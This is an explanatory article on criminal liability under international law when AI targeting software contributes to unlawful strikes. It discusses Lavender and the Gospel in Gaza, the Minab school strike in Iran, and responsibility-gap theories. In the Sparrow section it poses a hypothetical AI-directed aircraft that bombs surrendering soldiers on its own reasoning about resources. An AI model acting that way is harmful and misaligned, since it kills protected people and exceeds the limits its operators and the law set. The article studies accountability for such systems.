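# Command responsibility and criminal liability when AI systems contribute to atrocities

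## How international criminal law assigns guilt, and where AI enters the decision

Under international criminal law, courts try individuals, rather than states, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Its main written source is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines both the crimes and the ways a person can be guilty of them. Courts also draw on customary international law (unwritten rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law) and on older judgments, many from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). All of this law developed around decisions that people made with the help of other people. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, attack them. Lawyers disagree about whether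 anyone can still be found guilty under the existing rules when an attack involving AI is unlawful.

A hypothetical strike shows the difficulty of assigning guilt. In a war between two states, one army uses software that combines phone traffic, drone video and vehicle movements to score how closely buildings resemble enemy command posts. The software flags a building, and an intelligence analyst looks at the entry for about a minute before approving it. A commander sees an approved target and authorises the attack, and a pilot drops the bomb. The building is a shelter, and the bomb kills forty people who had fled the fighting.

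The analyst, the commander and the pilot are the obvious suspects, but the list also includes the general who set the rules for approving targets, the officials who tested and bought the software, the engineers who trained it, the executives who sold it, and perhaps a minister who had demanded more strikes. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) uses the established term "problem of many hands" for cases like this, where so many people contribute at such different times that it is hard to pick out the one responsible. The ICC cannot try the company or the software, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the court to natural persons. Coco reports that most scholars also reject the idea of a guilty machine, since a program has no awareness or intent and punishment would mean nothing to it. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons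 likewise agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines.

### When a breach of the law of war is a crime

Only some breaches of international humanitarian law, the law on how parties to a conflict may fight, can send a person to prison, so forty civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) presents breaches and crimes as a set of nested categories. The broadest covers every breach of international law by a state. Within it are breaches of humanitarian law, then the serious violations that count as war crimes, and finally the "grave breaches" listed in the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I of 1977.

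A state can be responsible for a breach without proof that any official was at fault, unless the particular obligation requires it. A prosecutor must prove more to establish guilt for a war crime, which Bo and colleagues divide into four elements: conduct by a human being in connection with an armed conflict; an act that seriously violates humanitarian law; a guilty state of mind (mens rea); and a recognised mode of liability, meaning a legal basis for holding the accused responsible for the crime.

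Three rules of humanitarian law govern the choice of targets. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on attacks to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

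The Rome Statute criminalizes violations of distinction and proportionality, but not of precaution. Article 8(2)(b)(i) and (ii) make it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive", a higher bar than "excessive" in Additional Protocol I. The Statute is stricter than the Protocol about attacks directed at civilians. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it kills or injures civilians, while under the Statute directing the attack at them is enough, even if none are hit. These provisions apply to wars between states. For civil wars, Article 8(2)(e) repeats the crime of attacking civilians but contains no crime of disproportionate attack.

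International criminal law has no crime of failing to take precautions, which matters for strikes that rely on software. If the analyst approved the flag without opening the army's own register of shelters, he probably breached the duty to verify, and his state may be responsible for that, but the breach alone does not make him guilty of a war crime. Bo and colleagues accept that such a failure could help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians, but it would then be evidence for a different charge.

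The commander can answer the charge of attacking civilians by saying that she took the building for a command post. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element of the crime, and an honest, firm belief that the target was military normally would. If she had doubts, the outcome depends on how strong they were and on the lowest degree of fault the applicable law accepts.

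### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how much blame they carry. The usual ranking runs from purpose through knowledge, recklessness and negligence down to strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. National systems set the boundaries somewhat differently, but small changes to the facts of the shelter strike will illustrate each level.

The commander acts with purpose if she knows that families are sleeping in the building and bombs it to kill them. She acts with knowledge if she does not want to kill civilians but is practically certain that she will. This would be the case if she ordered attacks on whatever the software flagged in a residential district after engineers had warned her that it was trained on footage of open desert and marks every crowded building in a city as a barracks. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the default rule on the mental element,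 covers both cases. It requires intent and knowledge, and it treats a person as intending a result if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Recklessness means going ahead despite awareness of a serious and unjustified risk. Here the commander has read a report that one flag in ten is wrong, sees that nobody has checked this building, and authorises the strike because the list is long. Civil-law countries have a related concept, dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing a result and accepting it. Legal texts differ on whether recklessness is enough for guilt, so this commander could be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute. The Protocol punishes attacks on civilians that a person carries out "wilfully", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the ICTY have both read to include recklessness. Article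 30 of the Statute does not mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that it generally excludes it, although Bo and colleagues record a continuing dispute about whether the separate word "intentionally" in Article 8 covers dolus eventualis.

A known error rate also makes recklessness harder to distinguish from knowledge. If one in ten flagged buildings is not military, there is only a risk that any particular one is a mistake. Among a hundred flagged buildings, it is almost certain that some are not military. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred flags are right is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. Article 30 does not specify whether a court should consider the single strike or the whole series.

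Negligence is the failure to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The analyst is negligent if his duties required him to check the register of shelters, he could easily have done so, and the possibility of a shelter never occurred to him. Coco notes that such negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. The closest thing to an exception is Article 28, which can make a military commander liable for subordinates' crimes that she "should have known" about.

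Under strict liability, a person can be guilty without being at fault. The commander would be guilty even if she had consulted the register, ordered another drone pass and taken legal advice, and the strike had still hit the shelter because enemy hackers had altered the data in a way no one could detect. Coco describes strict liability as a significant departure from the principles of international criminal law, though some scholars have proposed it for especially hazardous uses of AI.

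### The modes of liability

Besides a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove the part that the accused played. The Rome Statute recognises the following modes.

| Mode of liability | Article | State of mind | Variant of the shelter strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime alone, jointly or through another person | 25(3)(a) | Intent and knowledge, unless the crime provides otherwise | A commander authorises the attack knowing that the building is a shelter |
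| Ordering, soliciting or inducing the crime | 25(3)(b) | Intent and knowledge | A general orders the commander to bomb shelters |
| Aiding, abetting or otherwise assisting, including by providing the means | 25(3)(c) | The purpose of facilitating the crime | An engineer deletes shelters from the software's no-strike list to help the general |
| Contributing in any other way to a crime by a group with a common purpose | 25(3)(d) | An intentional contribution, made to further the group's criminal aim or in knowledge of its intention | A contractor keeps the software running, knowing that the unit means to hit shelters |
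| Command responsibility | 28 | Military: knew or should have known. Civilian: knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | A superior learns that her forces are bombing shelters on purpose and does nothing |

Customary law differs from this list in some respects. For example, tribunals outside the ICC have convicted aiders and abettors who knew they were assisting a crime but did not act for that purpose.

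Each of these modes except commission requires a crime that somebody else commits or attempts. If nobody, including the analyst and the commander, had a guilty mind, then the engineer assisted no crime and the superior had none to prevent or punish, however careless they both were. Coco argues that the same is true of fully autonomous systems, because a machine cannot form mens rea and so what it does on its own is not a crime that a person can abet. This dependence on someone else's crime explains much of the worry about a responsibility gap, where a serious wrong occurs and no person can fairly or lawfully answer for it. Commission through another person is more flexible, because Article 25(3)(a) applies whether or not that other person is guilty. An engineer who secretly relabelled the shelter as a command post, so that an unsuspecting commander would destroy it, could be guilty as a perpetrator.

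### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the invented strike is a decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, such systems date back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, and machine learning has since replaced much of the hand-written logic with patterns drawn from data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts them by function. Some organise and describe sensor data. Others predict, for instance, whether a person belongs to an armed group, and others prescribe a course of action, such as which target to strike and with what weapon. A single product may do all three.

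An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares sensor data with a target profile that people defined beforehand. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Bo and colleagues found in 2022 that states had not agreed on a definition. That may have changed on 4 September 2026, when a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted its final report on these weapons by consensus. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the deal.

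In law, autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems differ in who makes the particular decision to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare what happens when each misidentifies a civilian as a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks unless something stops it, whereas the decision-support system displays a false entry that leads to harm only if a human believes it and acts on it.

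When a strike begins with an AI system's recommendation, a person still chooses which building to hit and when. That act is clear, and the argument will be about what the person knew. With an autonomous weapon, as Bo and colleagues stress, the person who activated it may not have known exactly what it would hit, where or when. The prosecutor then has to prove a guilty state of mind about an outcome that was still undetermined at launch.

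However, the human may contribute very little to the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues report concern that people will become "rubber stamps" for the machine, especially when the fighting moves fast. Blanchard and Bruun trace this danger partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary information. The analyst who spent a minute on the shelter may have shown this bias. His approval is still legally his own act, even if he added nothing to what the software proposed.

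The same weapon can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently, so a court would need to know which mode was on. Because military AI systems vary in ways like this, Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another, and they ask writers to name the system they mean.

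### Where software enters the targeting sequence

Military manuals differ, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into a cycle of four phases. First, leaders set the campaign's aims. Staff then identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. Next, forces carry out the mission, and finally the military assesses the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back on one another.

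An autonomous weapon operates only while forces carry out the mission. AI decision support can be used at any stage of the targeting cycle, although Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that its use for setting overall aims was more an aspiration than a reality. It is used mainly in identifying targets, where it nominates and ranks people or buildings, helps match weapons to targets and may estimate civilian harm. During the mission, it can track a target and alert operators when a particular phone reaches a particular place. After the attack, it can help assess the damage.

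In the hypothetical strike, the decisive error therefore came well before the commander saw anything. That is typical of targeting even without AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work. The commander judges a file prepared by other people and now partly by software.

This affects guilt because the crimes depend on what the accused knew. Suppose the building really had housed a command post on its top floor, with the forty civilians below, and the software had estimated that three civilians were inside. The charge of disproportionate attack under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) requires knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive, and three deaths might not be. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew the estimate was badly wrong. Similarly, if the software's assessment after a strike wrongly shows no civilian deaths,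 a superior further up the chain of command may never learn of a crime she had a duty to punish.

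## What is known about AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran

The best-documented cases come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and from the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Israeli and American officials have confirmed that their forces use software to help find targets. The details that would matter most to a prosecutor, such as how long an officer looked at a file or which warning a commander saw, come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said about Gaza, and the Pentagon has said little about Iran.

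### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

In November 2023 the Israeli military published an article about its "target factory" that described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to a human researcher. Its targets are buildings and other structures. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military once produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new machine produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021.

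Lavender is an Israeli military AI system that identifies people as potential targets. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience of using AI to generate targets. They described software that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for people who resembled them, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Changing phones often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score. Someone had to choose the score above which a person became a target, and the officers said this threshold changed. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people.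 Nobody has published a count of how many of them the air force attacked.

The officers said that commanders approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure could be quite different, because a lower cut-off adds weaker matches and because the staff judged errors by the army's own idea of who counts as a militant. The people reported to have been listed by mistake included police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the officers are right, commanders knew of the error rate before they relied on the list, and that knowledge is important to any argument about intent.

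One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and getting through dozens a day, and described the human contribution as "a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when one entered the family home, where the air force could bomb him. The officers said that hours could pass between the alert and the bomb, and that some strikes killed a family after the man had left. They also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), a New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, partly supports this. It reported that an order of 7 October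 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack, but said its methods remained lawful.

The Israeli military responded to the Lavender reports by saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

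Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with an officer's public remarks. In April 2024 The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by a colonel who headed data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The colonel described using machine learning in May 2021 to find unknown members of Hamas squads by their resemblance to known ones, and added that people, not software, made the decisions. So there is good evidence, independent of Abraham's sources, that the military had a tool of this general kind. The 37,000 names, the 10 percent error rate and the 20-second review rest on the word of the officers who spoke to Abraham. The main dispute is over what happened between the software's output and the strike. The military says that analysts investigated each person afresh, while the officers say that analysts mostly didn't do this in the first weeks.

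### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

On 31 October 2023 Israeli aircraft bombed a crowded part of the Jabaliya refugee camp in northern Gaza. Israel said it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander it accused of helping to plan the 7 October attack, along with other fighters in tunnels below. Hamas denied that any of its commanders had been there.

AI's part in the strike became public only in April 2025, through *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, by Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer of The New York Times. Three Israeli and American officials told them that Israeli intelligence had been unable to find Biari, so it turned to an audio tool it had developed about ten years earlier but never used in battle. After engineers in Unit 8200 added AI to the tool, officers listened to Biari's calls and used it to estimate the approximate area he was calling from. The military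 bombed that area, reportedly despite internal warnings. The article cites a London-based conflict monitor's count of more than 125 civilians killed.

The officers already knew who their target was and were using the software to locate him. If Israel's account is correct, the strike killed its intended target, so the difficult legal questions concern the number of civilians nearby and what the commanders expected. An approximate location makes those questions harder because a larger search area can mean more bombs and more homes within their reach. A court would also want to know what the warnings were about, since a warning that the tool was untested raises a different issue from a warning that hundreds of people lived in the buildings above. A military spokeswoman declined to discuss particular technologies with the newspaper and said the military was still investigating the strike.

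### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan, while classes were in session. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, but an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed the number of munitions among the facts still unknown in July.

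The death tolls differ, and some of the figures come from a government at war with the one that fired.

| Origin of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils |
| United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Letter from US senators, July 2026 | at least 175 | about 120 |

The prosecutor's count also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the mission's figures. The senators' letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, presents its numbers as reported ones. The two counts that followed an investigation are almost identical. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has published many of the victims' names, grouped by age.

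The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Munitions experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to use in this war. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Shalev reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March, then said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Late that month he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, but in July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

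### How the school came to be on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval compound. A wall had separated the two for about ten years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the coordinates, still listed the building as part of the base in its database. The Washington Post (2026) gave a slightly different account, reporting that the target list identified the building as a factory.

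The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war and left a note, which the people preparing the strike missed because the military's systems did not share information. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) dates the first concern to 2019 and describes the school as one entry on a preselected list of verified targets. If both accounts are correct, someone had certified the building as a military target before the war started, although a colleague's doubts were recorded in another system.

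A second group of warnings reached further up the chain of command. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* notes that these prompts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. Two of the sources said the commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published any record of the prompts.

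The analyst's note and the database alerts are different kinds of evidence in a criminal case. The note concerned this site, but no public account shows that a commander read it. Commanders reportedly knew about the alerts that information on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. It is not publicly known whether any of them saw an alert on the school's own entry. A commander who overrode a general alert covering hundreds of targets would have known less about the school than one who had read that a wall now separated it from the base.

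Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That would be a breach of humanitarian law by the United States, though not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Such inquiries usually apply the reasonable grounds standard, which is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. The State Department later said it did not find the report credible.

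### Whether AI selected the school

The American military used AI to choose targets in Iran. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

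No public evidence shows that Maven, Claude or any other AI selected the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. According to Just Security, however, investigators were still considering an AI-assisted targeting system as a possible cause, alone or combined with human error. What is known about the old database entry favours the human explanation, because a wrong label already on a verified list could have led to the strike without software contributing.

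According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October 2026 that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributed the failure to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. If that is accurate, AI contributed in some way, but "overreliance" could mean several things. Maven might have given the old entry a higher priority. Staff might have assumed that software had already compared the building with recent images, or skipped a manual check because the system produced targets faster than people could examine them. All of these would still involve human error, so the October report doesn't necessarily contradict the March ones, but different people would be at fault in each case.

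Maven's reported accuracy is also inconclusive evidence about the Minab strike. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are two years older than the strike and measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the known error at Minab concerned what a building was used for.

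It is also unclear how much a person had to do before Maven's suggestions led to an attack. Rozouvan writes in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that once a person approves a target, Palantir's platform can connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Nobody has shown that American forces used the platform that way in Iran.

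### The unpublished investigation

According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said in March that the Pentagon would release a full report. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. Cohen's sources said that the command never ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that it restricted the interviews with the service members involved to a handful of officers. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military.

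About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete report in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a version of the annual defence bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of its release. Its reported conclusions, including the one about AI, are therefore still known only second-hand, and the secrecy would also hinder any trial.

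### Who stood at each decision point

The table below sets out the people reported to have had a part in each decision. Almost none of them has been publicly named.

| Decision point | People marked by Lavender | Strike on Ibrahim Biari | School at Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tool or data | Data scientists who trained the system | Unit 8200 engineers who added AI to the audio tool | DIA staff responsible for the database; the analyst who noted changes at the site |
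| Setting the terms of use | Commanders who approved the list after the sample check and set limits on civilian deaths | Not publicly known | Senior commanders who, according to CNN's sources, put speed ahead of re-verification |
| Choosing the target | Lavender proposed names above a cut-off that officers set | Intelligence officers, who were already looking for Biari | Staff who put the building on the verified list; AI's part unknown |
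| Checking the target | Intelligence officers: about 20 seconds each by their account, an independent examination by the military's | Officers who listened to the calls; those who reportedly gave warnings | Staff and commanders who received the alerts |
| Authorising the attack | Commanders, not publicly named | Commanders, not publicly named | Senior US commanders |
| Carrying it out | Israeli aircrews | Israeli aircrews | US Navy crews who launched the missiles |
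| Investigating afterwards | Not publicly known | The Israeli military, which said in 2025 that it was investigating | A general from outside Central Command, whose report Central Command received in April |

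## The view that AI leaves no one criminally responsible

Many people had a part in the strikes on Gaza and Minab. Some philosophers and lawyers nevertheless argue that when an attack goes wrong because of an AI system, perhaps none of the people involved is to blame. The argument originally concerned machines in general, including office elevators. Others then applied it to weapons and, more recently, to software that recommends targets.

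### Machines that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, he argued, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the device will do. A user who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, just as someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the device does something else, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

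Matthias argues that nobody can write a manual specifying how a machine that keeps learning will behave. He imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but cannot predict what the elevator will do on a given morning. For Matthias, a good average "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine", so it does not settle who is responsible for a particular error.

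Matthias described a gradual loss of control as programming methods changed. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, though people can still test its behavior. If the network keeps learning in use, earlier tests no longer fully describe it, and it has to make errors to improve. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

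His argument is weaker for a system that engineers train, test and then freeze, because its users can at least learn how often it errs. The hand check of several hundred Lavender names was such a test. A court would need to know whether the software in a given case was still learning when the army used it.

### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

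He first considers the programmers. They would be at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. A system that learns can also act in ways its programmers did not predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does.

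Sparrow argues that the remaining candidate, the machine, cannot be held responsible, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a being whose suffering would move us. A grieving relative, for example, would take no comfort from hearing that the robot had been poorly maintained.

His argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. A means of fighting is permissible only if someone can usually bear fair responsibility for the deaths it causes.
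2. A person bears fair responsibility for a death only if he or she could control or predict the choice that led to it.
3. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and neither its programmers nor its commander can control or reliably predict those choices.
4. So, negligence and deliberate misuse aside, neither the programmers nor the commander bear fair responsibility for the deaths.
5. The weapon cannot bear it either, because nobody can punish a machine.
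6. There are no other candidates.
7. So nobody bears fair responsibility for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

The first premise is that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for the decision to kill them. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He allows for occasional accidents because he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

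The third premise requires a far stronger kind of autonomy than the usual legal definition, which even a landmine might meet. Sparrow has in mind machines with something like beliefs and desires, which they revise as they learn. He argues that such a machine could be independent enough to relieve its commander of blame without being a fit object of blame itself, and he compares it to a child soldier. Child soldiers make real choices that their commanders don't fully control, but they are too young to be blamed for them.

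The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a solution. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight, and in 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of doing so. Lawmakers made the adults who sent the children liable because the children could not fairly be held responsible. They could similarly make it a crime to deploy an unpredictable weapon, which the Statute does not currently do.

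### The legal version

Sparrow's conclusion is about the ethics of using a weapon. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the argument about legal guilt. A fully autonomous weapon could fire on a surrendering soldier, but it could not have a guilty mind, so a court would have to find a person who did.

An operator or commander who deployed an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be directly responsible, but one who expected it to attack lawfully normally would not be. Command responsibility seems to fit better, because the weapon acts somewhat like a subordinate, but Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles. First, the weapon commits no crime, so there is none for the commander to prevent. Second, she may have had no warning, and it is unclear what would count as one, such as whether a mistake by one weapon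 puts her on notice about every weapon with the same software. Third, she cannot punish a weapon. Fourth, she cannot stop it if it acts too fast or the communications link fails.

Whether a lack of warning prevents a commander from being held liable depends on which law applies. Human Rights Watch relied on a standard under which a commander is liable only after receiving alarming information. Article 28 of the Rome Statute appears to set a stricter standard for military commanders, who can be liable if they "should have known" about the crimes.

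Human Rights Watch argued that civil lawsuits would not fill the gap either. American law gives the military and many of its contractors immunity, and a scheme that compensated victims without proof of fault would not condemn anyone. The organisation accepted that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy. It called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

Acquaviva (2023), in *Crimes without Humanity*, examines the responsibility gap through "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons. The ICC treats someone as a principal perpetrator if they had the power to decide whether and how the crime took place. If the two concepts of control matched, the person in control of the weapon would also be the obvious defendant. But Acquaviva finds that meaningful human control is hard to define and to apply consistently. The link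 between a person's conduct and a death is especially hard to establish when drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves. He thinks criminal law can help set standards after the event, but that new legal frameworks are also needed.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, extends the argument to decision-support systems, using the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? as a case study. She argues that the systems' opacity and bias obscure both the criminal act and the state of mind behind it, which could let commanders evade liability. She calls this accountability gap "potential" and believes a change in the law could close it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, also see a gap, and discuss the Gaza systems under the heading "An Illusion of Human Control".

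### Four sources of the gap

These writers describe several problems, and a remedy for one may not solve the others. The most basic is the lack of a guilty mind, since everyone involved in a strike may honestly believe that the target is military. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, sees a difficulty even when someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. She distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from explainability (why it does it). Learning systems can be hard to predict and hard to explain, especially in changing surroundings such as a battlefield. The user may therefore want a crime to happen but lack the awareness of the outcome that prosecutors may have to prove.

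In the problem of many hands, by contrast, there may be plenty of fault, but it is spread so thinly or confusingly that no one person's share amounts to a crime. Human Rights Watch expects programmers and operators to blame each other. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) formally describe two ways group decisions go wrong. They call a person responsible for a bad outcome if some action open to that person would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. There is a gap when nobody meets this test, and responsibility is diffused when several people do. In one of their examples, a prisoner on death row will live only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If both refuse, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither could have saved him alone.

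On this test, a strike that needs approval from both an analyst and a commander leaves no gap, since either could have stopped it. A gap appears when it takes two people to prevent the harm. Suppose a building comes off the target list only if an analyst reports that its use has changed and a database manager accepts the report. If neither acts, each can truthfully say that acting alone would have achieved nothing. However, the test leaves out knowledge, which is central to criminal guilt. A pilot who could have refused to fly is responsible under it, even if he had no reason to refuse.

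Opacity makes an error harder to foresee and harder to explain afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when it fails. Coco adds a "problem of many things", in which a system learns from huge and varied datasets and there may be no one who knows everything that shaped its output. But an opaque model doesn't necessarily hide the human decisions around it. A court can ask who set the cut-off for Lavender's scores, and what that person knew about the error rate, without understanding how Lavender computed them.

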